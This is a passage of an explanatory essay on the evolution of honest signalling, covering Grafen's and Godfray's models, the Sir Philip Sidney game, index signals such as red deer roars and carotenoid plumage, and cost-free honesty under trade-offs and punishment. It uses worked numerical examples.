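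Grafen stated in words that a signal must cost the wrong signallers more, but his mathematical condition is broader because it concerns the *ratio* of cost to benefit. This ratio can be lower for hungry chicks even if begging costs all chicks the same, because hungry chicks benefit more. Chisausky and colleagues argue that begging equally hard may well cost a hungry chick more than a well-fed one, because the hungry chick is weak. Begging can still be honest if the extra benefit outweighs the extra cost.

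According to *One problem, too many solutions*, the economists Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson showed that the cost of signalling at an honest equilibrium in Godfray's model is proportional to what the parent loses by handing over the food, and that the ratio depends only on how closely parent and chick are related. How much a chick stands to gain affects the cost only indirectly, by changing how much food the parent gives.

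### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Maynard Smith reduced the problem to a game small enough to solve by hand. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, the Elizabethan poet and soldier who supposedly gave his water to another wounded man as he himself lay dying on a battlefield, saying "thy necessity is yet greater than mine". Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. I. When is signalling too costly?*, credit the game to Maynard Smith and to a 1992 paper by Rufus Johnstone and Grafen.

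A parent has one item of food and a chick that is either needy or healthy. Only the chick knows which it is. The chick can beg, which lowers its fitness by c, or stay silent. The parent then keeps the food or gives it to the chick. A chick that gets the food has a fitness of 1, minus c if it begged. Without the food, a needy chick loses a and a healthy chick loses a smaller amount, b. The parent has a fitness of 1 if it keeps the food and loses d if it gives it away. Because they are relatives, each also counts the other's fitness, weighted by their relatedness k.

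Suppose parents feed chicks that beg and nobody else. This is the right rule for the parent if

k × b < d < k × a,

so that feeding is worthwhile only if the chick is needy. A chick that begs successfully gains a or b from the food, but it pays c and also suffers k × d through its parent's loss. Needy chicks will therefore beg and healthy ones will stay silent if

b − k × d < c < a − k × d.

For example, let k = 0.5, a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and d = 0.2. The parent should feed a needy chick, since 0.5 × 0.8 is more than 0.2, but not a healthy one, since 0.5 × 0.3 is less. A healthy chick would like the food anyway, because it would gain 0.3, and its parent's loss of 0.2 would count for only 0.1 to the chick. Begging is honest if it costs between 0.2 and 0.7. If the food were worth less than 0.1 to a healthy chick, it would not want to deprive its parent, and begging could be honest even if it cost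 nothing.

*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* describes the game as a simplification of Grafen's model and a standard illustration of the handicap principle. But the game's logic is closer to that of Godfray's model, because begging costs both chicks the same amount, c, and they behave differently because the food is worth more to one of them.

The game also shows that, as in Spence's job market, a stable signal can cost more than its information is worth. With the same numbers, begging must cost at least 0.2 to stay honest. If half of all chicks are needy, then even at that lowest cost the parent's total (its own fitness plus half the chick's) averages 1.275 and the chick's total averages 1.2. If the parent always gave up the food without any begging, both would do better, with totals of 1.3 and 1.4. This arrangement is also stable, because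 on average a chick needs the food enough to justify the parent's loss.

Simulations suggest that learners may settle on the arrangement that uses no signals. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, agents playing the game by reinforcement learning learned to give and receive the food without a signal over a range of payoffs. They did so less often as the payoffs approached the edge of that range, but still in most runs. Most of these models show that an honest equilibrium exists, but that doesn't show that animals or anyone else will reach it.

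Evidence on what begging costs chicks is mixed. *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging* reports costs that had not appeared in the short term, while *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* reports no harm to health. Neither result settles whether cost keeps begging honest, because an experimenter would also have to measure how much the extra food benefits a well-fed chick.

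### From useful trait to costly signal

Grafen's 1990 model starts from displays whose only use is to impress, but real signals often begin as traits with another use. A bird needs a tail to fly, and if stronger males fly best with longer tails, females can use tail length as a cue, a trait that is informative but did not evolve to inform. Once females respond to it, males benefit from growing their tails a little longer than flight requires. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) asked how far this exaggeration goes in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*.

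They give each male a best trait size for purposes other than signalling, n(q), which rises with his quality along a straight line of slope β. His fitness is

w = exp(λp) × exp(−½[(a − n(q))/σ]²).

The first factor is the benefit of a good assessment, and λ sets how much female preference matters. The second factor is a bell curve that peaks at the trait's best practical size. A male loses fitness as his trait departs from that size in either direction, and he loses it faster if σ is small.

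This model produces a difference in costs without any further assumption. If a weak male and a strong male both grow a long tail, the weak male loses more because his tail is further from the length that suits him. Biernaskie and colleagues conclude that the signal is always honest at equilibrium if the best practical size rises with quality and males gain something by exaggerating.

How much they exaggerate depends on the slope. Set λ and σ to 1 and write g for the gap between a male's actual trait and his best practical size. At the margin, a male gains 1/A′(q) from a slightly larger trait, because that is how much it improves his assessment, and he loses g. Setting these equal gives A′(q) = 1/g. Since the practical optimum itself rises at rate β, the gap grows with quality at the rate

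g′ = 1/g − β.

The worst male doesn't exaggerate at all. The gap then widens quickly and levels off at 1/β, where the right-hand side is zero. The formula for fitness gives the cost of exaggeration to the best males:

| Slope β | Gap for males of high quality | Fitness they lose by leaving the practical optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | approaches 0.5 | about 12% |
| 1 | approaches 1 | about 39% |
| 0.5 | approaches 2 | about 86% |

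If the slope is steep, a weak male would have to grow a trait that suits him very badly to look strong. Few would gain by doing so, which means strong males don't have to exaggerate much to stay distinguishable. If the slope is shallow, strong and weak males have nearly the same practical optimum, so copying does weak males little harm until strong males have exaggerated a great deal. As β becomes very large, the harm honest males suffer from exaggerating approaches zero.

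This model is probably the best modern defence of the tradition that runs from Zahavi through Grafen. It explains both extravagant and low-cost signals, whereas Grafen's 1990 model predicted that honest signals would always be costly. It also makes the testable prediction that traits that started as good indicators of quality should be less exaggerated than traits that started as poor ones. However, like the defence by Chisausky and colleagues, it drops the idea that waste makes signals reliable. The most wasteful signals in the model are the ones that started as the weakest cues.

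The evidence so far is suggestive. Biernaskie and colleagues cite research on barn swallows which found that the tail length best suited to flight would convey almost everything a female needs to know about a male, and barn swallow tails are not very exaggerated. They suggest that the peacock's train may have started from a much weaker relationship between tail length and male quality, but nobody has measured it. They also concede that females may be less likely to evolve a preference for a weak cue, which would make costly handicaps rarer than the model alone implies.

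This may help someone choose which proxy to reward. A proxy that able and honest people produce in abundance anyway needs little added cost to stay informative, while one that barely differs between good and bad performers may need a large added cost.

### What the models hold fixed

These results depend on a number of things staying the same while signallers and receivers adjust to each other:

- Signallers cannot change their quality. Grafen's males are stuck with their q, and in Spence's example schooling teaches nothing. Spence allowed that schooling might be somewhat productive, but if it were productive enough for everyone to want it, it could stop being a signal.
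- Signallers know their own quality, and receivers see the signal perfectly but have no other information. Grafen thought that more realistic versions, with several signals or with errors on both sides, would be much harder to analyse.
- Receivers have already learned what each signal means. Spence's employers eventually find out how productive their workers are, and natural selection has adjusted the responses of Grafen's females. A receiver who never discovers its mistakes would have no such correction.
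- The value of a good assessment doesn't depend on what everyone else is doing. Grafen admitted that this can fail. If many males die from displaying, females meet fewer of them and can't afford to be so choosy.
- Signallers have no reputation to protect. Spence chose job applicants partly because each of them enters the market too rarely to build one.

The most important of these fixed quantities is the cost schedule, which gives the cost of each possible signal to each type of signaller. In Spence's example, the certificate always costs less able workers y, and they never find a less costly way to get it. Grafen's males always survive with probability q^a, and Biernaskie and colleagues assume that the relationship between quality and the best practical size does not change as signalling evolves. If a unit of schooling in Spence's example costs the less able c1 and the able c2, the requirement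 must lie between 1/c1 and 1/c2. With c2 at 0.5, a fall in c1 from 1 to 0.6 means that only requirements between about 1.67 and 2 still work, and once c1 reaches 0.5, none do.

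## Index signals: displays that cannot be faked

Spence's and Grafen's models stop working once weak signallers find a less costly way to produce the signal. Defenders of index signals argue that some signals can't be faked, because the signaller's body and the laws of physics determine what it can produce. Maynard Smith and the biologist David Harper set out this view in a 1995 paper and a 2003 book. If nobody can fake a signal, receivers can trust it even when it costs almost nothing to send.

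Penn and Számadó find a similar distinction in Magnus Enquist's 1985 models of animal fights. Enquist distinguished between signals that vary because animals make different choices and signals that vary because animals perform differently. Any toad can choose to threaten a rival, but a small toad can't choose to croak as deeply as a large one.

### The red deer's roar

In the autumn breeding season, red deer stags guard groups of females, called hinds, and roar at rivals. Body size strongly affects who wins a fight, so a rival would benefit from knowing how big the roaring stag is.

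The pitch of a roar depends on how fast the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate. The sound then passes through the vocal tract, the airway between the larynx and the lips or nostrils. The air in this tract has resonant frequencies, called formants, and it strengthens the parts of the sound near them. Fitch, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations*, compare the effect to a cello and a violin playing the same note. The pitch is identical, but the cello sounds darker because its larger body resonates at lower frequencies.

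If the vocal tract is a simple tube of length L, closed at the larynx and open at the mouth, its formants are

c/4L, 3c/4L, 5c/4L, and so on,

where c is the speed of sound, about 350 metres per second in warm, humid air. Neighbouring formants are therefore c/2L apart. A 50 cm tube has formants at 175, 525 and 875 Hz, with a spacing of 350 Hz, and a 70 cm tube has a spacing of 250 Hz. Real vocal tracts are not uniform, which shifts individual formants, so researchers usually estimate the spacing from several of them.

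The vocal tract grows roughly in proportion to the rest of the body, so a larger stag should have a longer vocal tract and more closely spaced formants. In *Anatomical constraints generate honesty*, Reby and McComb looked for cues to age and weight in the roars of red deer stags. They argued that earlier researchers had paid too little attention to formants. In adult stags, neither pitch nor vocal fold length correlates with weight.

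Playback experiments show that deer respond to formants. Researchers used a computer to alter the formants of recorded roars and played them to wild deer. Stags guarding hinds reacted more aggressively to roars altered to sound like a larger rival's, and stretched their own vocal tracts further when they replied. Hinds in oestrus preferred the roars of apparently larger stags.

Garcia, Charlton and colleagues (2013), in *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0)*, changed only the pitch of roars, playing them at 70, 100, 130 and 160 Hz to each of eight stags in Richmond Park, London. The stags looked towards the loudspeaker in all 32 trials and roared back in 30, but pitch had no significant effect on any of the six responses measured. Eight stags are too few to rule out a small effect. Still, stags seem to respond to the feature of a roar that tracks size and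 to ignore pitch, which doesn't.

The experiments also show that formants are a reliable index of size only when the signaller has to make the sound with a throat. Real stags treated the roar of a large stag as a real threat even when it came from a portable loudspeaker.

### When every stag exaggerates

In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*, Fitch recalls that he and David Reby were surprised to discover in 2001 that some deer have a permanently low larynx. Biologists had long believed that only humans had one, and that it was an adaptation for speech. A low larynx lengthens the vocal tract, which makes the caller sound larger.

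Red deer stags pull the larynx even further down towards the breastbone as they roar. According to *Static and dynamic formant scaling conveys body size and aggression*, the larynx usually reaches its lowest point towards the middle of the call, but in especially intense roars the stag pulls it down before he starts. Fallow deer bucks stretch their vocal tracts by an average of 52% in each groan, according to *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration*.

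Formants can be an index of size even if stags can change them at will. Suppose a small stag has a vocal tract of 50 cm at rest, a large one has 60 cm, and both can stretch it by half. The table gives the spacing of their formants. Closer spacing makes a stag sound larger.

| | Small stag | Large stag |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stretches | 350 Hz | 292 Hz |
| Only the small stag stretches | 233 Hz | 292 Hz |
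| Both stretch | 233 Hz | 194 Hz |

The first small stag to stretch his vocal tract sounds larger than his larger rival, so stretching should spread. Once all stags do it, the large stag sounds larger again, by the same proportion as before. Listeners that have adjusted to the new scale can judge size as well as they did before. A stag that didn't stretch would seem smaller to them than he is, so all stags have to exaggerate even though none gains an advantage by it.

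This depends on every stag stretching its vocal tract by about the same proportion. If small stags could stretch theirs by 80% and large ones by only 50%, both would reach 90 cm and sound identical. The breastbone prevents this because the larynx can't go past it, and the distance between them is greater in a larger animal. Garcia and colleagues report that formant spacing at full stretch is still a reliable cue to a stag's size.

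Charlton and Reby (2016), in *The evolution of acoustic size exaggeration in terrestrial mammals*, found similar results across species. In their data for males of 35 species, formant spacing falls with body mass raised to the power 0.34, so a species eight times as heavy has formants about half as far apart. A simple tube whose length grew with the cube root of body mass would behave in much the same way. Body mass accounted for 79% of the variation in spacing among species without special anatomy for lowering the formants, and 58% among species with it, which followed a roughly parallel line at lower frequencies. Charlton and Reby suggest that the breastbone and other parts of the skeleton limit how far these species can exaggerate their size.

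The lower figure may mean that exaggeration makes formants somewhat less informative, though the two groups contain different species. The comparison also can't show how well a hind could rank two stags of nearly the same size.

Pisanski and Reby (2021), in *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, used recordings of 20 men and 20 women who spoke vowels normally and then tried to sound larger or smaller. Listeners overestimated the height of men who were trying to sound larger by an average of 3.4 cm. But they ranked these men by height about as accurately as when the men spoke normally, with a correlation between judged and actual height of 0.48 for exaggerated voices and 0.44 for normal ones. Taller men lowered their formants more, so exaggeration did not erase the differences between them.

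Only some people exaggerate their voices at any given time, so listeners have to work out who is exaggerating before they can correct for it. Roaring stags may not pose this problem. Listeners correctly classified voices as normal, exaggerated or understated 51% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. When Pisanski and Reby asked a second group to look for deception before judging each speaker's height, that group's errors were about half as large. An exaggerated index can therefore preserve the order of signallers and still mislead receivers about any one of them.

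### Carotenoid colours

Many birds and fish owe their red, orange and yellow colours to carotenoids, pigments that animals have to get from food. Guppies and house finches that eat too few carotenoids while their colours are developing end up duller. Most carotenoids that animals eat are yellow, so a red bird has usually converted yellow pigment into red.

Biologists have two main explanations of why such colours might be honest. The first is that carotenoids are scarce and useful for health, so only a healthy bird can spare many for its feathers. Only the second, the shared pathway hypothesis, would make colour an index. It holds that the conversion of yellow pigment to red depends on the same processes that keep cells working, especially respiration, by which cells release energy from food. A bird with poorly functioning cells would then produce little red pigment however much yellow pigment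 it ate.

Weaver, Santos and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Carotenoid metabolism strengthens the link between feather coloration and individual quality*. If colour is honest because carotenoids are scarce, pigments that go straight from food to feathers should be as informative as converted ones. If it is honest because of the conversion, converted pigments should be more informative. The team combined 191 results from 50 studies of 19 species of perching birds. For values this small, the scale used for the figures below is close to an ordinary correlation.

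| Measure of quality | Converted pigments | Unconverted pigments |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Resistance to parasites | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Reproduction and parental care | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Immune function and oxidative state | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Body condition | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Only the top three figures for converted pigments are clearly above zero. This doesn't establish that converted pigments are better indicators than unconverted ones. When the two are compared directly, the difference is clear only for resistance to parasites, and for all measures together its range of uncertainty includes zero. Colour also accounts for only about 7% of the variation in measured quality (a correlation of 0.26). That is modest for a signal that birds supposedly can't fake, though rough measures of quality may explain some of the weakness.

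*Seasonal but not sex-biased gene expression of the carotenoid ketolase, CYP2J19* reports that in wild southern red bishops, an African songbird, redness was unrelated to the activity of the gene for converting yellow pigment to red. Body condition didn't predict redness or gene activity.

*Wild common crossbills produce redder body feathers when their wings are clipped* reports another awkward result in its title. Clipped wings presumably make flying harder, so if redness showed how well a bird was doing, we might expect these birds to be duller. Their cells may have been working harder and made more pigment as a by-product. A physical link makes a signal reliable only about the thing it is linked to, so in that case redness would be an index of how hard the cells are working, which isn't what a female wants to know.

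A signaller can also leave the link between quality and display intact but produce the same appearance another way. The orange spots of male guppies contain carotenoids, which come from food, and pteridines, which guppies make themselves. A male on a poor diet could in principle use pteridines to look as orange as a well-fed one. A female that judged him by colour alone would then learn less about his diet.

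Some birds seem to intensify their colour without using more pigment. McCoy, Shultz and colleagues, in *The Corruption of Honest Signals*, examined a genus of tanagers, *Ramphocelus*, with an electron microscope and chemical analysis. Only the males have elaborate microscopic feather structures that amplify the colour, although both sexes of a species have equivalent amounts and types of carotenoid pigments. McCoy and colleagues interpret these structures as a deceptive element in an otherwise honest signal.

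They found that pigment alone doesn't explain why males are more colourful than females, but comparing the sexes can't show whether females misjudge the males. If every male has the structures and they intensify colour to the same degree, the best-pigmented male will still be the reddest, just as the largest stag still sounds the largest. The signal loses information only if poorly pigmented males can grow structures that make up the difference.

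### Why a constraint would last

Rhinoceros beetle horns suggest how a body could tie a signal to quality. In *A Mechanism of Extreme Growth and Reliable Signaling in Sexually Selected Ornaments*, Emlen, Warren and colleagues (2012) found that the horns respond more strongly than other body parts to nutrition and to interference with insulin signalling, a hormonal system that adjusts growth to food supply. Poor feeding therefore stunts the horns more than the rest of the body, which makes them a sensitive guide to how well the beetle has eaten.

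But the horns' sensitivity to food could itself evolve. The index hypothesis alone doesn't explain why mutants whose horns grow large regardless of food haven't taken over.

Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry (2014), in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, answered this by adding a mechanism of signal growth to a costly signalling model. They found that natural selection can favour an index because dishonesty would be costly. Suppose that half of all beetles are well fed and half are badly fed. A large horn is worth 3 to any beetle, but growing and carrying one costs a well-fed beetle 1 and a badly fed beetle 5. A gene that produces a large horn only in well-fed beetles gains 2 half of the time, an average of 1. A gene that always produces a large horn gains 2 half of the time and loses 2 the other half, an average of 0. The first gene therefore spreads. If a large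 horn cost a badly fed beetle only 2, the second gene would average 1.5 and spread instead, so a large horn would no longer indicate that a beetle was well fed.

On this account, the two theories explain different things. The growth mechanism explains how the body produces an honest signal (the proximate explanation), while the cost of dishonesty explains why natural selection keeps that mechanism (the ultimate explanation).

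Számadó and colleagues (2026) use the same distinction to argue that index signals are not an alternative to theories based on costs or trade-offs. If a constraint prevents faking today, biologists still have to explain how it arose and why selection hasn't removed it. They also say the proposed physical constraints remain untested. It is very hard to tell whether an animal is unable to fake a signal or would merely lose more than it gained by faking it. They suggest even the stag's roar may be honest because stags face different trade-offs in how they use their resources.

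The history of the larynx supports this objection. A stag can't pull his larynx down past his breastbone, but his ancestors had higher larynges, and selection lowered them over generations. The correlation between formants and size also doesn't show that small stags can't grow longer vocal tracts.

The best reply separates two relationships behind the roar. Physics fixes how the length of the vocal tract affects the spacing of the formants, so that relationship needs no evolutionary explanation. The relationship between body size and vocal tract length did evolve, but selection may preserve it for reasons that have little to do with signalling. In their 2018 model of how useful traits become signals, Biernaskie and colleagues showed that signals are honest if the best size of a trait for its practical function rises with quality. The vocal tract fits this description well. It has to carry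 air and food and fit inside the head and neck, so its best practical length presumably rises with body size. A large stag's vocal tract would suit a small stag badly. Fitch mentions a possible example of such a drawback in humans, whose low larynx appears to increase the risk of choking.

This reply explains why the constraint lasts by pointing to a cost that a faker would bear, so it concedes much of Számadó and colleagues' argument. This leaves the narrower claim that an animal may be unable to fake a signal during its own lifetime, even if its descendants could.

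### Several signals at once

A receiver that can't fully trust one signal can compare it with others. Bownds (2026), in *From Animal to Humans*, reprints the abstracts of a forthcoming article by Hex and colleagues about multimodal communication, which uses several channels, such as sound and movement. Hex and colleagues argue that multiple channels protect honesty in three ways:

- If changing conditions make one channel unreliable, another may still work.
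- Receivers can compare the channels and notice when they don't match.
- A more complex signal is harder to fake as a whole.

Using several channels gives more protection when a signaller has to fake each one separately. Suppose a faker has a 30% chance of faking each of three channels. It will fake all three less than 3% of the time if each needs a different trick, but 30% of the time if one trick works on all of them, in which case the extra channels add no protection.

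Stags attend to both a rival's roaring rate and his formants. Lowering the larynx changes the formants but doesn't help a tired stag keep roaring, so the two signals are hard to fake together. The human voice is easier to fake. Speakers in Pisanski and Reby's study lowered their pitch and formants together. Listeners associate both with height, although pitch accounted for less than 3% of the variation in height within each sex. A second signal can therefore make deception easier if receivers trust it more than they should.

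A reader of the article, whose comments Bownds also published, raises a related objection. Comparing channels works if they all come from one sender, but online a receiver often gets a composite of fragments from different people, selected by algorithms and packaged for effect. Channels that match may then only make a simulation more persuasive.

### A test for an index

To judge whether a signal is an index, it helps to ask what the signaller would have to change to break the link between signal and quality, and how long that would take.

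| Signal | What would break the link | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Formants of a human voice | Lowering the larynx, within narrow limits | A moment |
| Formants of a roar at full stretch | A longer neck or a different skeleton | Many generations |
| Red from converted carotenoids | Another pigment, or feather structures that amplify colour | Generations |
| Size of a beetle's horn | Horn cells that respond less to nutrition | Generations |
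| Formants of a roar from a loudspeaker | A setting in a computer program | Seconds |

Whether an index signal can be faked depends on who is signalling and how quickly receivers can respond. An experimenter can make a change in seconds that would take deer many generations to evolve. Receivers have time to adjust to a trick that evolves over generations, but one that takes only a moment can deceive them before they adjust.

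Sometimes the only way to improve a signal is to improve the quality itself. This is partly true of a beetle's horn that is also a weapon, because growing a bigger one makes the beetle a more dangerous opponent. *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* describes a model in which signals that double as weapons evolve to be larger than signals that serve only as displays, other things being equal. Program tests and proof checkers are attempts to give AI systems a proxy that they can improve only by doing the task.

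## The view that deception must cost, but honesty need not

Even a signal that looks impossible to fake, such as a stag's roar, may stay honest because of what a faker would lose. Several biologists, among them Peter Hurd, Thomas Getty, Szabolcs Számadó and Dustin Penn, have argued that this potential loss is what keeps signals honest when the signaller's and receiver's interests conflict. In their view, an honest signaller may lose nothing by signalling, and even a very costly signal can be dishonest.

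### A two-type game

Suppose a signaller is either able or less able, and a receiver gives it something worth 1 if the receiver believes it is able. Receivers start out trusting anyone who sends the signal. The table shows who will then send it under three sets of costs.

| Cost to the able | Cost to the less able | Who signals | What the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | Only the able | Who is able |
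| 0.9 | 0.9 | Both | Nothing |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | Neither | Nothing |

If the signal costs able signallers 0 and less able ones 1.5, the less able stay silent, because sending it would cost them more than the 1 they would gain. Only the able send the signal, so it is honest even though nobody incurs a cost. If it costs everyone 0.9, both types come out 0.1 ahead by sending it, at least until receivers notice that it means nothing. At 1.1, both would lose 0.1. Raising a uniform cost never separates the types, because both stop signalling at the same point.

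The types can also differ in how much they benefit, as hungry and well-fed chicks do. If signalling cost both types 0.9 but the response were worth only 0.5 to the less able, only the more able would gain by signalling.

Hurd worked out general conditions for games of this kind in 1995. Számadó and Penn, in *Why does costly signalling evolve?*, restate them. Write V(H) for what a high-quality signaller gains from a favourable response and C(H) for the extra cost it pays to signal, with V(L) and C(L) for a low-quality one. If the two parties are unrelated, and the receiver gains by favouring only high-quality signallers, honest signalling is stable when

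C(H) < V(H) and C(L) > V(L).

Neither condition requires C(H), the cost to honest signallers, to be above zero. It has to be above zero only if something ties it to the cost that deters dishonest signallers.

Signals can even benefit both able and less able signallers whatever the receiver does, as Számadó modelled in *Honesty needs no cost*. Suppose an able signaller gains 2 from either a plain signal or an impressive one, while a less able signaller gains 2 from the plain one and 0.5 from the impressive one. A less able signaller that switched to the impressive signal would lose 1.5 to gain 1 from the receiver's response.

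### Signals that vary by degree

Honest signals can easily be free when there are only two types of signaller, because there is a gap in quality between them. When quality varies continuously, every signaller is tempted to exaggerate slightly to pass for one that is slightly better. In 2001, Michael Lachmann, Számadó and Carl Bergstrom showed that even then the cost to honest signallers can be arbitrarily close to zero, if the cost curve has the right shape.

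Suppose a male of quality q can display at strength q at no cost, and that being judged one unit better is worth 1 to him. If each unit of exaggeration costs 2, he won't exaggerate at all. But this cost curve has a sharp corner at q. On a smooth curve, the first bit of exaggeration costs almost nothing, so nearly every male exaggerates a little. If exaggerating by g costs ½k·g², exaggeration levels off at 1/k as quality rises. The cost to males at that level is 1/(2k), which is 0.5 when k is 1 and 0.005 when k is 100. Females who have adjusted to the exaggeration can still judge males correctly.

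Sometimes an honest signal costs almost nothing because it is a by-product of the quality it signals. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* describes a simulation in which cooperating bacteria give off a baseline signal at no extra cost, while bacteria that don't cooperate incur a cost to produce the same signal. Bacteria that signalled without cooperating appeared only when signalling and responding both cost very little, and even then they stayed very rare.

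Getty questioned whether better signallers must have lower costs. He argued that they must instead be more efficient at turning advertising into fitness. Chisausky and colleagues think this is not quite right either. In their example, which could describe a hungry chick and a well-fed one, the hungry chick does best by begging at an intensity of about 5.7 and the well-fed chick at about 2.6. Yet the hungry chick gets only about 1.1 units of benefit for each unit of cost, against 3.8 for the well-fed one. It begs harder because extra begging is still worthwhile for it at intensities where the well-fed chick would do better to stop. By the researchers' account, honesty requires only that signallers of different quality do best with different signals.

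### Costs that make no difference to honesty

In a 2023 paper, Számadó and colleagues prove that the cost to honest signallers does not affect stability. They start with the amount the receiver wants to give and ask which cost curves would make the signaller request exactly that amount, rather than assuming a cost curve and looking for an equilibrium.

Let z be the amount of food a chick requests, ẑ the amount its parent would like to give, and B the benefit of the food to the chick. Signalling adds a further term T to the chick's fitness, which is negative if signalling is costly. Near ẑ, honesty requires

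T = D − B′(z − ẑ) − (½B″ + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

where B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit at ẑ, and ε is any positive number. The term with B′ cancels the chick's wish for more food, so that its fitness curve is flat at ẑ. The squared term makes that point a peak rather than a trough. D is the effect of signalling on a chick that makes the honest request, and nothing restricts it.

For example, suppose the benefit is 6z − ½z², so that the chick would like 6 units of food, and the parent prefers to give 4. Then B′ is 2 and B″ is −1. Setting ε to ½ removes the squared term and leaves T = D − 2(z − 4).

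| Chick requests | Benefit of the food | Fitness if D = −3 | Fitness if D = 0 | Fitness if D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| 6 | 18 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

The chick does best by requesting 4 whether honest begging costs it 3, costs nothing or benefits it by 3. Számadó and colleagues show that honest signals can also be cost-free or beneficial in models like Grafen's, where survival and mating success are multiplied together.

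This result is less surprising given that D, in the example, is the same whatever the chick requests and so doesn't affect the request. A chick that requested nothing would get a T of D + 8. Apart from the food, begging for 4 therefore leaves a chick 8 worse off than requesting nothing in all three cases, including the "free" one. Similarly, whenever the curves are smooth and the signaller wants more than the receiver wants to give, T must be falling at ẑ, so a slightly weaker signal would always give the signaller a higher T.

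Whether an honest signal is free therefore depends on what we compare it with. That may be why the economists Bernheim and Bodoh-Creed (2023), in *Pervasive signaling*, read earlier biological work as showing that when types vary continuously, free signalling is typically impossible except in knife-edge cases. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the two-type game, because an able signaller gives up nothing.

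As the 2023 paper acknowledges, its model doesn't determine how strong the signal is at each level of quality. The model therefore allows "honest" equilibria in which a good and a bad signaller send equally strong signals. It needs a further assumption to rule these out and ensure real honesty.

### Whether Grafen misread his own model

Grafen said that his 1990 model vindicated Zahavi. He concluded that signals are honest because they are costly, that they evolve because they are costly, and that honesty requires waste. Penn and Számadó argue that he misinterpreted the model.

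Penn and Számadó reject all three conclusions. The males in the model spend only what it takes to attract females, so they waste nothing. Grafen wrote that "the signal is selected because it reduces the fitness of its bearer", but his next sentence explained that the signal reduces one component of fitness and more than makes up for this by raising the other. Számadó and colleagues (2026) also accuse him of a logical error, since a signal can be both honest and costly without the cost keeping it honest.

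Grafen had a proof that honest signals must be costly, so the critics need to explain where the cost came from. In their 2023 paper, Számadó and colleagues trace it to the assumptions that a stronger signal always costs more and that the worst signallers send no signal and incur no cost. Anyone who signals more than the worst must then incur some cost. Without these assumptions, the cost at equilibrium can be positive, zero or negative.

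Both assumptions seem reasonable for a peacock's train, and the critics accept that such assumptions may be realistic in some cases. Grafen's result holds where his assumptions do, but he was wrong to extend it to every signal of quality. The charge of misreading is fair for the words "waste" and "because", but less fair for the mathematics, which does show that honest signallers bear some cost in a large and plausible class of cases, though not that the cost is high.

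### Why these authors speak of trade-offs

In a trade-off, more of one benefit means less of another. Számadó and colleagues (2026) propose a "signalling trade-off theory", which holds that under a conflict of interest, signals are honest when signallers of different quality face different trade-offs. Better signallers gain more mates for the same loss of survival.

They prefer "trade-off" partly because "cost" describes only half of what keeps signals honest. They joke that the name "beneficial signalling" would be as good, and as wrong, as "costly signalling".

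Grafen's model also has no separate cost term, only survival and mating success, both of which increase the male's fitness. In the earlier example with r at 3, a male of quality 0.4 who displays honestly lowers his chance of survival from 100% to about 21%, but his total fitness is about 70% higher than if he hadn't displayed and females had taken him for the worst male. The display is therefore very costly if measured by survival alone, but beneficial if measured by descendants.

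The word also connects signalling to life-history theory, the branch of biology that studies how organisms divide resources between growth, survival and reproduction. Getty recommended this connection in 2006. The theory already had an explanation for why males with large ornaments often survive better than others: some males have more resources for everything, just as people with big houses tend to have big cars.

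The theory is also meant to explain deception. If edible and toxic butterflies face the same trade-off in producing a wing pattern, both can produce it. Számadó and colleagues also expect an animal close to death to display more than its condition warrants, because it has little future survival to trade away. Many studies support this, but not all do. Deceptive signals can also be costly. A bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure a predator from its nest takes a risk, but it gains more than it loses.

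A weakness of the theory is that it is hard to refute. Számadó and colleagues predict that biologists will find a suitable trade-off in every honest communication system, but they add that it may not be obvious. A biologist who failed to find one could always suppose that it was hidden. Számadó and colleagues criticise defenders of the handicap principle for responding to disappointing measurements by hoping that some other cost will turn up, but the same objection could apply to their own theory. The theory is easier to test when someone specifies the trade-off in advance.

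### Honesty enforced by punishment

In the clearest cases of cost-free honest signals, other animals impose the cost of deception. In one of Enquist's 1985 models of fights, weak and strong animals compete for a resource, and each can signal at no cost that it is weak or strong. Penn and Számadó explain that honesty is stable if a weak animal that pretends to be strong gains less from scaring off other weak animals than it loses by fighting strong ones.

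For example, suppose two animals meet over food worth 10, and each can claim to be strong or weak at no cost. Two honest weak animals have a minor scuffle that costs each of them 1, and each wins half the time, for an average of 4. A weak animal that claimed to be strong would scare off another weak one and get the full 10, a gain of 6 over honesty. Against a strong opponent, an honest weak animal runs away and gets nothing, but a bluffer takes a beating that costs it 20. If half of all opponents are strong, bluffing gains an average of 3 from encounters with weak opponents and loses an average of 10 from encounters with strong ones. If only a tenth are strong, it gains 5.4 and loses 2. Bluffing does worse than honesty on average once strong animals make up more than about 23% of the population.

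Chisausky and colleagues give the example of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*, in which better fighters have more broken-up facial markings. The markings probably cost very little to produce, but poor fighters with the markings of good ones suffer much more aggression from other wasps. This is better evidence than most measurements of signal costs because it concerns what happens to cheats. Completing the argument would also require knowing how much a cheat gains when rivals back down.

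Punishment, unlike production costs, depends on other animals to carry it out. If every animal is honest, those that stop checking others' claims save effort, and cheats could then return. Enquist's model avoids this problem because strong animals fight rivals for the food anyway, so punishing bluffers takes no extra effort. Punishment can also take little effort in other cases. Chisausky and colleagues mention that receivers may ignore a known cheat's later signals, though this requires them to meet the cheat again and recognise it.

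### How waste can shrink as signals multiply

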